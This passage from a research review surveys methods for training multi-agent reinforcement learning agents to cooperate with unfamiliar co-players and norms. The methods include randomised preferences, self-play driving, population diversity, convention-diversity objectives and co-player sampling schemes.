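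The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this might make an agent pay attention to its co-player. In Baker's version, mutual cooperation gives both players 2 and mutual defection gives both 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2. Let *a* be the weight a player gives its own reward, and 1 − a the weight it gives its co-player's. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4a − 2(1 − a) = 6a − 2, compared with 2 for cooperating. In a single round, defection is therefore better if *a* is above 2/3 and cooperation if it is below, whether the co-player cooperates or defects.

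With two players, the program puts them in separate groups half of the time, in which case *a* is 1. When they are in the same group, *a* exceeds 2/3 a quarter of the time. A co-player therefore has a one-round reason to defect in five eighths of episodes and to cooperate in the other three eighths. An agent with noisy information can't be sure which kind of co-player it has met, but it can learn something from the co-player's moves.

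Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, with no shared rewards and no noise. Agents trained in the ordinary game always defected. Those trained with random, uncertain preferences learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned a conditional policy. Higher levels of noise in training made cooperation emerge sooner.

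Baker also removed or altered parts of the method to find out which ones mattered.

| Change to the training | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Both players receive identical noisy information | They always defect |
| Players receive different information, but with equal amounts of noise | They cooperate, but often with a constant defector too |
| Players in a group share rewards almost equally, with no noise | Reciprocity never emerges |
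| Players never meet earlier versions of the policy | Reciprocity is much less stable |

The first result is the most useful for judging diverse training in general. Preferences still varied from episode to episode, but the agents did not learn to respond to each other. They did learn to when each had private information that the other could infer only from behaviour. Variety among co-players seems to help most when an agent needs to find out whom it has met and has no easier way than watching them.

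In a three-player version, two randomly chosen players met in each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out of the game until the last round, then paired it with a program that had either always cooperated or always defected. The agent usually matched the program's behaviour even though they had never played each other. Agents trained without uncertainty did not learn this. In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish a former partner from a constant defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the former partner, but only if training had included both uncertainty and frequent play against earlier versions.

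The same training led agents to form teams. In a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy, each player can choose a partner. Two players that choose each other get 2 each, while a player whose choice is not returned loses 2. Selfish agents ended up earning nothing, but agents with randomised preferences formed pairs and mostly kept them. In Oasis, a physics simulation with three agents and enough food for two, a single agent accounted for as many as 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Agents that learn to choose partners can therefore also learn to exclude others, which is a concern when a newcomer joins the group.

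These experiments provide limited evidence about how agents cope with unfamiliar norms. The test partners were constant programs or versions of the same policy, and the cooperative move in the Prisoner's Dilemma is obvious. Stastny and colleagues found that reciprocal agents can mistake a different norm for defection, and nothing in Baker's training teaches an agent to tell the two apart.

It is also unclear how widely uncertainty matters. Baker tried the method in Cleanup and in Harvest, a relative of HarvestPatch. Agents reached high collective rewards in both, and adding uncertainty made no important difference. Because Baker measured collective reward, the result does not show whether the agents had become reciprocal or simply more cooperative.

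### Randomised rewards at scale in self-driving

The largest experiments with randomised rewards come from research on driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to drive in a simulator called Gigaflow without recordings of human drivers. The agents drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days of training. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, all controlled by one neural network.

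At the start of each episode, every agent received its own random reward weights. The weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 3 and the weight on running red lights from 0 to 1. Other weights covered comfort, lane position, reversing and driving in the right direction. The network took an agent's weights as an input, so it could learn a different style for each combination. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic.

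These weights affect other road users indirectly, through how much risk an agent takes. They are not social preferences in the SVO sense, because no agent receives any of another's reward. As in Baker's experiments, an agent could not see what its co-players were rewarded for. It saw their positions, sizes and speeds, but not their goals or reward weights.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained policy on three benchmarks where other programs controlled the surrounding traffic, and it beat the best earlier systems on all three. In one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions. These results are better evidence of generalisation than a median return inside the training population, because the agent had not trained with these drivers. But most of the other vehicles followed simple rules for keeping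 a safe distance, so the test involved unfamiliar drivers more than unfamiliar norms. The better-known result, an average of 3 million km between incidents, comes from self-play with every agent set to drive safely.

The benchmark scores alone do not show how much of the success was due to randomised rewards, because Gigaflow also varied the maps, vehicles and traffic lights. Up to 5% of agents also sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

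Several later systems use this idea. In *CoPark* (2026), which trains agents to park, each agent draws separate weights for reaching its goal and avoiding collisions, so styles range from cautious to aggressive. *Pictura* (2026) draws new weights for each agent in every episode, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) randomises the weights in training and fixes them when the policy is in use.

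Different rewards do not always lead to different behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tested this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a smaller system modelled on Gigaflow and a map of Tartu, Estonia. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 (the maximum was 1) were involved in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The weight on leaving the road had less effect. Vehicles with very low weights left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference, so three quarters of its range added no variety in how often vehicles left the road.

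Sisask and colleagues also found that reward randomisation had not brought one convention into line with human practice. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line where drivers should give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the line from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case. The agents had learned a way to decide who goes first that worked among themselves but ignored the rule a human driver would expect them to follow.

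This is partly because their rewards did not penalise crossing the line and their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. But the result also points to a weakness of varying rewards inside one network. *SHRED* (2026), which gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and dynamics, notes that Gigaflow's variety comes mainly from the inputs to a shared network. A cautious driver and an aggressive one can take different amounts of risk and still share a habit about who goes first. If every co-player has that habit, an agent gets no practice with drivers who follow a different one.

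Gigaflow's policy also has no memory of earlier steps. It can change lanes when a car cuts in, but it can't take into account that the same car drove aggressively a minute ago. Responding to what others are doing at the moment is a more limited ability than working out over time what rules they follow.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by self-play with fixed rewards for up to 100 billion steps. A driver with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among vehicles that followed a standard rule-based model. More training did not close the gap, and a more detailed reward made it larger. The researchers describe Gigaflow's randomised rewards as a promising but resource-intensive solution. They used a network trained with randomised rewards to create aggressive,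 normal and cautious test traffic, but the driver whose failures they measured had trained on a fixed reward. A direct test of whether randomised rewards help would be to train two otherwise identical drivers, one with fixed and one with randomised rewards, and compare them in the same unfamiliar traffic.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, argue that randomising and tuning rewards is a laborious and unreliable way to make agents drive like people. They instead gave their agents a simple fixed reward, plus a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. Among replayed human drivers, agents trained with and without the human data both completed about 97% of their drives without colliding or leaving the road, but those without it caused a collision in 2.1% of cases, compared with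 0.7% for those with it. The replayed drivers could not react to the agent, and neither group had trained with randomised rewards, so the study does not show which method is better. Agents could, however, learn from the human data which of many workable ways of driving people use, which they cannot learn from random reward weights.

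## Larger populations and deliberately different conventions

Gigaflow's drivers could all share one habit about who goes first because a single network controlled them. Agents with separate networks can form different habits, and the simplest way to get more habits is to train more agents. Researchers have also saved old versions of agents as extra co-players and rewarded new agents for playing badly with earlier ones.

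### Measuring variety in a population

A larger population isn't necessarily a more varied one. To compare populations, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure called expected action variation. It is roughly the chance that two random members of a population act differently in the same state. The calculation has four steps:

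1. Agents from every population in the comparison play a number of episodes, and the researchers draw random states from these to form a common pool.
2. They show each state to each agent many times and record how often it chooses each action.
3. For each pair of agents in a population and each state, they add up the absolute differences between the two agents' frequencies and halve the total. This is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the agents have no action in common.
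4. They average the distances over all states and pairs.

For example, suppose agents X and Y can eat, wait or leave when they reach a patch of apples. The table gives the frequencies in that order.

| State | Agent X | Agent Y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple left | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Full patch | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.1 |

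The expected action variation of this population is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3. If a third agent joins and behaves exactly like X, the three pairs have distances of 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the average falls to 0.2. Adding agents therefore doesn't always raise the measure.

Reading the distance as the probability that two agents act differently is exact only for agents that don't randomise. For example, an agent that eats half the time and waits half the time will often act differently from a perfect copy of itself, but the distance between them is 0.

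### Training more agents

McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. The program drew each episode's players from the population at random, with replacement, so a population of one amounts to self-play. Each agent trained for the same number of steps regardless of population size. The researchers then tested agents in groups that combined two populations.

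| Game | Players' interests | Variation, 2 agents | Variation, 8 agents | Score, 1 agent | Score, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Mixed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 191.6 | 184.2 |
| Traffic Navigation | Coordination | 0.08 | 0.18 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked | Shared | 0.15 | 0.54 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
| Capture the Flag | Two opposing teams | 0.19 | 0.44 | 751 | 1,123 |

Variation rose with population size in all four games. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, agents from larger populations scored higher (p = 0.008). In Capture the Flag, Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, rose from 751 for a population of one to 1,145 for a population of 16. That gap corresponds to winning about nine matches in ten. Almost half of the gain came from adding the second agent, and going from eight to 16 added only 22 points.

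Traffic Navigation and HarvestPatch, the only mixed-motive game of the four, showed no benefit from larger populations. In HarvestPatch, the test for an effect of population size gave F(3,16) = 0.06. F compares the differences between population sizes with the differences between runs of the same size, and chance alone would produce a value of about 1.

Variety may still help in mixed-motive games despite this result. With five runs per population size and a standard deviation of about 30 points between runs, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 40 points. The test also placed one agent among five from another population, so its harvest depended heavily on whether those five spared the last apples. The populations' habits may also never have clashed, in which case there was no brittleness for variety to reduce.

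McKee and colleagues also applied their measure to agents with different SVOs. In HarvestPatch, variation within populations of four was 0.30 when all members had the same SVO and 0.37 when their SVOs ranged from 0° to 90°. Agents with no SVO also scored 0.30, so most of the variation came from separate networks and separate experience.

### Saved checkpoints

Agents that train together also adapt to each other. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that in games with shared rewards this pushes a population towards a single way of playing. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, keeps the partners apart in two stages:

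1. They train 32 partners separately in self-play, each from a different random seed. They save every partner at three points: before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end.
2. They train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 saved versions. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right. The saved versions, or checkpoints, provide different levels of skill without extra training.

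Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and measured which part of it mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode.

| Test partner | Full method | Without checkpoints | Without checkpoints, but with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

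In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent also scored higher than teams with any alternative agent, and participants preferred it as a partner.

The agent trained without checkpoints still had 32 skilled partners, each free to develop its own conventions. Yet when paired with the imitation of human players, it delivered fewer than half as many soups as the agent trained with checkpoints, so variety in skill mattered greatly. This is likely because clumsy partners create many unfamiliar situations, which *OvercookedV2* identifies as largely responsible for failures with new partners in the original Overcooked. The success of Fictitious Co-Play is therefore better evidence that agents can learn to cope with imperfect partners than that they can learn to follow unfamiliar conventions.

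Training partners with different random seeds doesn't guarantee that they learn different strategies. In *PopGen*, nearly all the self-play partners in Overcooked specialised in fetching onions, so the agent that trained with them rarely needed to fetch any. When it played with new partners, it put no onions in the pot, and it scored 0 with the partner that suited it least.

*PopGen* also separates the number of partners from the number of strategies. Its partners are programs written by a language model, which first describes each program's strategy in words. Every training pool had eight places, filled with copies of one to eight different programs. With one or two strategies, every trained agent scored about 0 with at least one new partner. With three or more, agents did markedly better, and their scores with the worst new partner averaged up to 39. The descriptions in the pool became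 more varied as the number of strategies rose to about four, but hardly changed in variety after that.

### Conventions made to be incompatible

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, don't leave the differences to chance. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another, and each new one earns a bonus for failing with those before it. The *n*-th convention maximises

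J(πₙ, πₙ) − α·J(πₙ, π\*) + β·M(πₙ, π\*)

The first term is the new convention's score when paired with itself. The second penalizes it for being compatible with any convention already in the set, because π\* is the earlier convention it works best with. The third corrects for a problem described below, and α and β are weights.

The effect appears in Bach or Stravinsky if the two players share their total payoff. Suppose the first pair has learned B, for a total of 5. With α = 1 and no third term, another B convention would be worth 5 − 5 = 0, because its players would coordinate perfectly with the first pair. An S convention would be worth 4 − 0 = 4. The second pair therefore learns S, although B has the higher total payoff.

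The subtraction also creates an incentive to cheat. A pair can begin with a secret handshake, such as one agent leaving a plate in an odd place for its partner to pick up. If the partner picks it up, the two must share a convention, and they cook as usual. If it doesn't, the agent ruins the game. The new pair's score with earlier conventions is then very low even if it cooks in exactly the same way as they do, and the handshake barely lowers its self-play score.

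Sarkar and colleagues use mixed-play to discourage sabotage. Each episode begins with a random number of steps in which actions come from a mixture of matching and mismatched pairs. The rest is ordinary self-play, and only the self-play part counts towards M. Cooperation can therefore still earn a reward after a failed handshake, so an agent can no longer treat the failure as a signal to sabotage.

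They tested this in Balance Beam, where two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first convention favored the right, so a useful second one would work well with a partner that favored the left.

| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Score with itself | Score with first convention | Games in which a player stepped off during mismatched play | Score with left-leaning partner |
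|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The second convention looked most different from the first when training left out mixed-play, but this was partly because its players deliberately lost games. When training put too much weight on mixed-play, those players followed the first convention in 24% of games.

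The researchers then trained a single agent to imitate eight Overcooked conventions while playing well with itself, and paired it with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen where players easily block each other, it averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

It is less clear that the extra conventions explain this. Of the situations that clearly fit one convention, about half fit the first, which was plain self-play, and 20 of the 25 participants followed it most often. Three of the eight conventions never came up. No participant kept entirely to one convention, though, so knowing several may have helped the agent when participants switched.

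Mixed-play doesn't always prevent sabotage. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran CoMeDi in a smaller Overcooked kitchen. Agents scored 220 with partners that followed the same convention. They scored only 2 with partners that followed a different one, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to block unfamiliar partners. A one-move game shows why hiding the partner's identity may not be enough. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

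| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the first convention is (B, E). The natural alternative is (A, C), which scores 1 with itself and 0 in both mismatched pairings, for a total of 1 − 0 = 1. But (A, D) scores 0.9 with itself and an average of −0.5 in its mismatched pairings, (A, E) and (B, D), for a total of 0.9 − (−0.5) = 1.4. Its total is higher even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Mixed-play conceals clues to a partner's identity, but here there are no earlier moves that could provide any.

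Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which rules out D. They give each agent a training partner called a manipulator. They train the agent only to maximise its reward with its manipulator, and they train the manipulator to behave in ways that make the agents incompatible with each other. In the small kitchen, the resulting agents scored 240 both with themselves and with each other. The kitchen apparently has few truly incompatible ways to cook, and the low scores between CoMeDi's conventions had come from sabotage. The new method takes about three times as long as the version without manipulators.

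### Different actions, same norm

McKee and colleagues note that expected action variation may overstate how many strategies a population contains, because different actions can lead to identical outcomes. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot act differently at many steps, but their partner wouldn't notice if one replaced the other. In one of Sarkar and colleagues' test games, many sequences of moves led to one reward and only one sequence led to another. A method that rewarded differences in actions typically found several routes to the first reward, while their own method consistently found both.

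The measure can also understate differences between norms. Suppose two groups in HarvestPatch both leave the last apple in each patch, but only one zaps anyone who eats it. The states in the pool come from the groups' normal play, where violations may be rare. If one state in a hundred shows a violation and the groups behave identically in all the others, the distance between members of different groups is at most 0.01, even though a newcomer who ate the last apples would be zapped in only one group. By contrast, two members of the same group who choose different routes half the time have a distance of 0.5.

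*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) contrasts measures of this kind with measures based on payoffs, such as which opponents a policy can beat. For cooperative games, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) counts partners as different only if they call for different best responses. By this standard, the two cooks are the same partner, while the two HarvestPatch groups are different if the newcomer would gain by eating last apples in one group and lose by doing so in the other.

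Researchers still use action-based measures of diversity but may need to supplement them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that its method produced partners whose actions differed about as much as those of partners from Fictitious Co-Play. To check that the method's own partners had formed distinct conventions, the researchers looked at what each one did in particular situations, such as those in a ring-shaped kitchen.

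### When interests conflict

Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were both designed for games in which all players receive the same reward, so a low score between two conventions is bad for everyone. In a mixed-motive game, one player may score low while the other scores high, so it matters whose reward the method subtracts.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the problem. In Baker's version, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. The first convention is to always cooperate. Each new convention is rated by its score when paired with itself minus a score from the mismatched pairing.

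| New convention | Subtracting its own reward | Subtracting the cooperator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Always defect | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |

Whether the method avoids defection or seeks it out depends on whose reward it subtracts. If it subtracts the cooperator's reward and the game is repeated, the best convention is to cooperate with players who follow the same convention and defect against everyone else. This scores close to 2 − (−2) = 4 per round once the players have recognised each other.

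The difficulty is smaller in bargaining problems. When two players follow different norms in Bach or Stravinsky, both get 0, so subtracting either player's reward has a similar effect. Stastny and colleagues show more generally that when clashing norms lead to a Pareto-dominated outcome, each player does worse than it would under the norm it prefers. In these cases, a low score is a better sign that two norms really differ.

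Mixed-play could make it harder for agents to learn norms that depend on sanctions, as many do. In a shared-reward game, an agent that harms an unfamiliar partner also harms itself for no reason, so it makes sense to train this behaviour away. But sanctions harm a partner too, and an agent that learns to keep cooperating after any surprise might learn a group's rule without learning how the group responds to violations.

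Lauffer and colleagues' requirement allows sanctions, because a policy that punishes only violations can be a best response to a partner that never commits any. By the same reasoning, the requirement alone does not exclude an agent that sabotages only after a failed handshake, so their algorithm also includes a small amount of training in which agents play with each other.

They tried the method on a mixed-motive game with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3) for the two agreements and a third option in which both players lost 1. The method found both agreements with the requirement, but without it, one of the two policies was sabotage. However, this game has only one move, so players cannot sanction each other, and they otherwise used the method to generate different conventions only in games with shared rewards.

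Another approach is to randomise the game's rewards during training. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* for trust dilemmas, where players can all do well by cooperating but ordinary training always settles on a worse equilibrium. They found several distinct strategies, including better ones, and then used these as co-players for an adaptive agent. With this method, researchers don't have to choose whose failure to reward, but they can find only behaviour that some set of rewards encourages.

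When interests conflict, training with partners that have stopped learning can also teach an agent to exploit them. In Overcooked, the best response to a partner helps that partner too, but in a social dilemma, the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to exploit it. A pool with many generous members gives an agent practice in this. Co-players that are still learning can change their behavior to resist exploitation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained with a mixture of fixed and learning co-players came to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

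### Going beyond the pool

A learner can practise only with the behaviour in its pool of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on games played by a population and uses the model to produce new partners. Agents trained with these partners did better with real people than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi. But one CoMeDi population had no strategies that used tomatoes, so the generative model trained on it produced none either, and agents trained with either the population or the model played poorly with people.

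Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, try to create behaviour that no earlier agent has shown. Their example is Chicken, a game in which players can be aggressive "hawks" or accommodating "doves". If all the agents in training have learned to prefer playing dove, training with saved versions of them may give little practice with hawks.

Their method puts some of the players in each episode under the control of a second network, which acts as a stand-in for strangers. Each player has a 20% or 40% chance of using the learning network, depending on the game, and otherwise uses the stand-in. The stand-in changes every five training rounds, in one of two directions:

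- In forward distillation, it moves closer to the learner's current policy. It then lags behind while the learner continues to improve, much like a saved checkpoint.
- In reverse distillation, it moves away from the learner's policy, so that actions the learner favours become less likely.

The forward step reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the reverse step increases it. Reverse distillation can move the stand-in further from the learner than added randomness can. If the learner chooses dove 90% of the time, maximum randomness gives an even split between dove and hawk, while reverse distillation can continue until the stand-in prefers hawk. The reverse step uses a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the forward step's to keep the stand-in competent.

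Feng and colleagues compared six methods in five games from Melting Pot, a test suite that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Bidirectional Distillation scored highest in 22 of the 25 test scenarios, including all five in Chicken and four of the five in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Feng and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best method in each scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the scores show the ranking but not the size of the differences in reward.

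The other rows of their results are just as relevant to mixed-motive games. One rival method drew co-players from a pool of current and past policies. The table compares its average rescaled score over the five scenarios with that of MAPPO, a standard training algorithm without such a pool.

| Game | MAPPO | Pool of past policies | Bidirectional Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
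| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The pool helped when the players only had to coordinate, but gave worse results than having no pool in the three games where the players' interests conflicted. This fits McKee and colleagues' finding that larger populations helped in Overcooked but not in HarvestPatch, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

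Reverse distillation still produces variety one action at a time. An action the learner avoids may belong to a different norm or may just be a bad move. Feng and colleagues tested each step's contribution only in Pure Coordination, where removing the reverse step clearly lowered the scores. They did not test whether the stand-ins in the social dilemmas followed a coherent norm.

*PopGen* starts from whole strategies instead. Its agents had the highest average score with new partners in all four tasks, though their lead over CoMeDi was within the margin of error in two. CoMeDi came closest to matching them when two agents had to choose one of four equally good meeting places, which is purely a problem of conventions. CoMeDi had the lowest worst-case scores of all the methods in foraging and hunting.

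A written description could specify a norm directly, including what happens to those who break it. *PopGen* hasn't tried this, since all its tasks have shared rewards. Turning descriptions into behaviour is also still unreliable. The model that wrote the programs judged from their play that they followed their descriptions in only about 66% of episodes.

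## How co-players are sampled during training

A pool of co-players may include many norms, but a learner only gets practice with the ones it encounters. The way the training program forms groups determines how often the learner encounters each norm and how many co-players in a group follow it.

### The training loop and its objective

Most of the methods described so far repeat four steps:

1. Draw a group. The program picks the players for one episode, usually the learner and some co-players from the pool.
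2. Play. The group plays the episode while the program records what each player saw, did and earned.
3. Update. The program adjusts the learner's weights. Co-players that are still learning get updates of their own.
4. Redraw. The program breaks up the group and draws a new one.

For their SVO populations, McKee and colleagues ran this loop in 100 copies of the five-player game at once, so each of the 30 agents played in about 17 episodes at a time, with different co-players.

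The learner's objective is its expected return over the distribution of groups:

J(π) = Σ q(g) · V(π, g)

Here g is a possible group of co-players, q(g) is the probability of drawing it, and V(π, g) is the average return of a learner with policy π in that group. The sum runs over all groups. A group with a tiny q(g) hardly affects J, so a policy can fail completely in that group and still be close to the best response.

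The objective is easiest to interpret when the co-players are frozen, meaning their policies no longer change. The learner then faces one fixed problem and has to do all the adapting. Frozen co-players can also require little computation, and the programs in *PopGen* add almost none to training. If the co-players keep learning, V changes as they do, and the learner's score may rise only because they have adapted to it, which doesn't help it with unfamiliar co-players. A pool can also mix frozen and learning co-players, as in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*.

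### How a mixed population can lose a norm

Suppose 27 agents in a population of 30 follow norm A and three follow norm B. They meet in random pairs, and an agent earns a reward of 1 if its partner shares its norm and 0 otherwise. A B-follower earns an average of 2/29, or about 0.07, per meeting. If it switched to A, it would earn 27/29, or about 0.93. Each agent that switches makes B less rewarding for those that remain. Once all three have switched, every pair will follow A, however the program shuffles the agents.

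In Köster and colleagues' berry field, agents that preferred blue and yellow similarly ended up planting red. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also found that selfish agents trained in one population behaved alike. Four agents at a time trained in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, a game in which joint cooperation brings the highest reward but cooperating alone brings none. The four agents cooperated to a similar degree in each game. That similarity is unsurprising in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the other two games have several equilibria. Agents with different social value orientations remained different, so varied preferences can preserve some variety among agents that train together.

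Both norms could also persist if agents learned to follow whichever one their group follows. But agents have little reason to learn this if they are almost never in a group that follows the other norm.

### What random groups teach

Suppose that the three B-followers in the same population never switch. An A-follower plays in groups of five, with four co-players drawn at random from the other 29 agents, so there are 23,751 possible sets of co-players.

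| B-followers among the four co-players | Possible sets | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,950 | 62.9% |
| 1 | 7,800 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 975 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 26 | 0.1% |

The A-follower meets at least one B-follower in 37% of its episodes, but B-followers are in the majority only when all three are present, which happens in 0.1% of episodes. Even then, one co-player also follows A, so the A-follower is never alone in following its norm.

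An A-follower therefore gets nearly all of its experience of norm B in groups where most players follow A. It may learn how to treat a newcomer, but it learns little about joining a group that follows a different norm. Each B-follower is the only one in its group in 74% of its episodes and is outnumbered in 98.5%, so almost all the pressure to adapt falls on the B-followers.

### Drawing whole groups

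The mix of co-players that an A-follower meets changes if A-followers and B-followers come from separate populations and the program draws all four co-players from the same one. The table shows the new mix, assuming that each population has enough members to fill a group.

| How the program draws the four co-players | Average number of B-followers | Episodes with a B majority | Episodes in which all four follow B |
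|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the mixed population | 0.41 | 0.1% | 0% |
| From population B in one episode out of ten, otherwise from A | 0.40 | 10% | 10% |
| From A or B with equal probability | 2 | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows contain almost the same number of B-followers, but in the second row they appear together, and the learner is the newcomer about 90 times as often.

How often the learner meets groups with a different norm affects whether adapting is worthwhile. Suppose that checking which norm a group follows lowers the learner's reward by c in each episode where the group shares its norm, and raises it by b in each episode where the group follows the other norm. If the other norm prevails in a share q of episodes, checking increases the average reward when q · b > (1 − q) · c. With random mixing, b has to be more than 900 times c. With a foreign group in one of every ten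 episodes, b has to be more than nine times c, and with equal shares it only has to be larger than c.

The populations also need to stay separate. If they keep learning while the learner visits them, they could adapt to the learner, and the learner could carry habits from one population to another. Sampling co-players as whole groups also leaves a gap in training, because the learner never meets a group whose members disagree about the norm.

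In a two-player game, one co-player is the whole group, so drawing whole groups is the same as drawing individual co-players. Most of the experiments on sampling use two-player games, so they can't show whether drawing whole groups helps.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents in a five-player game, Externality Mushrooms, in which players choose between mushrooms that mainly reward themselves and ones that reward others. They froze five bots with social value orientations from −15° (competitive) to 90° (altruistic) and trained a selfish learner with four of them at a time. This allows only five different groups of bots, each with at least one selfish or competitive bot and at least two generous ones. In every test scenario, however, the unfamiliar co-players were either all cooperators or all defectors.

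The learner scored 0.62, where 1 is the best agent's result in each scenario and 0 is the worst agent's. Selfish agents that had trained only among themselves scored 0.66. When the researchers added two earlier versions of each bot to the pool, the learner's score rose to 0.76. This also increased the number of possible groups from five to 1,365, but Madhushani and colleagues attribute the gain to practice with less skilled bots. A learner that trained with current and earlier versions of selfish bots scored 0.85, which supports their view.

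### Copies of the learner

An agent may also need to work with copies of itself. Melting Pot, for example, draws agents with replacement in its tests, so the same agent can fill several places. Drawing with replacement during training gives an agent some practice at this. If groups of five are drawn from 30 agents, an agent meets at least one copy of itself in about 13% of its episodes.

For each episode, Madhushani and colleagues chose between self-play and population play with equal probability, and in population play they drew agents without replacement. They avoided pure self-play because playing only with copies skews an agent's incentives. Self-play also leaves fewer episodes in which the learner can meet another norm. If half of all episodes are self-play, a 10% chance of meeting a foreign group falls to 5%.

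*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) defines a group partly by how many copies of the learner it contains. Self-play is therefore one of the groups that the program can draw, and its share can change during training. The other copies are slightly older versions of the learner, which makes the learner's problem more stable.

### Choosing difficult co-players

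So far, every co-player in a population has had the same chance of being drawn. *PopGen* instead ranks co-players by how well the learner does with them, and draws those with low scores more often. According to *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), this shifts training from the average case towards the worst case. The learner in that study trained with uniform sampling, because favouring some co-players could have given it an unfair advantage over other methods.

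A low score doesn't always mean that the learner has something to learn. Regret is a better guide, because it compares the learner's return with the best return that anyone could achieve in the same group:

R(π, g) = max over π′ of V(π′, g) − V(π, g)

Suppose player 1 always chooses Bach in ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs used earlier.

| Co-player | Return | Best possible return | Regret |
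|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Always plays S | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Never goes to a concert | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling co-players by low scores favours the S-player and the absentee equally, although player 1 can learn nothing from playing with the absentee. Sampling by regret favours only the S-player. If player 1 opens with B and then copies its co-player, its regret with the S-player falls to 2, so regret can reward a conditional policy.

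Villin and colleagues start by giving all groups equal probability. They then repeatedly estimate the learner's regret in each group, shift probability towards groups with high regret, and update the learner. They compare this with uniform sampling and with worst-case sampling, which shifts probability towards groups where the learner's score is low.

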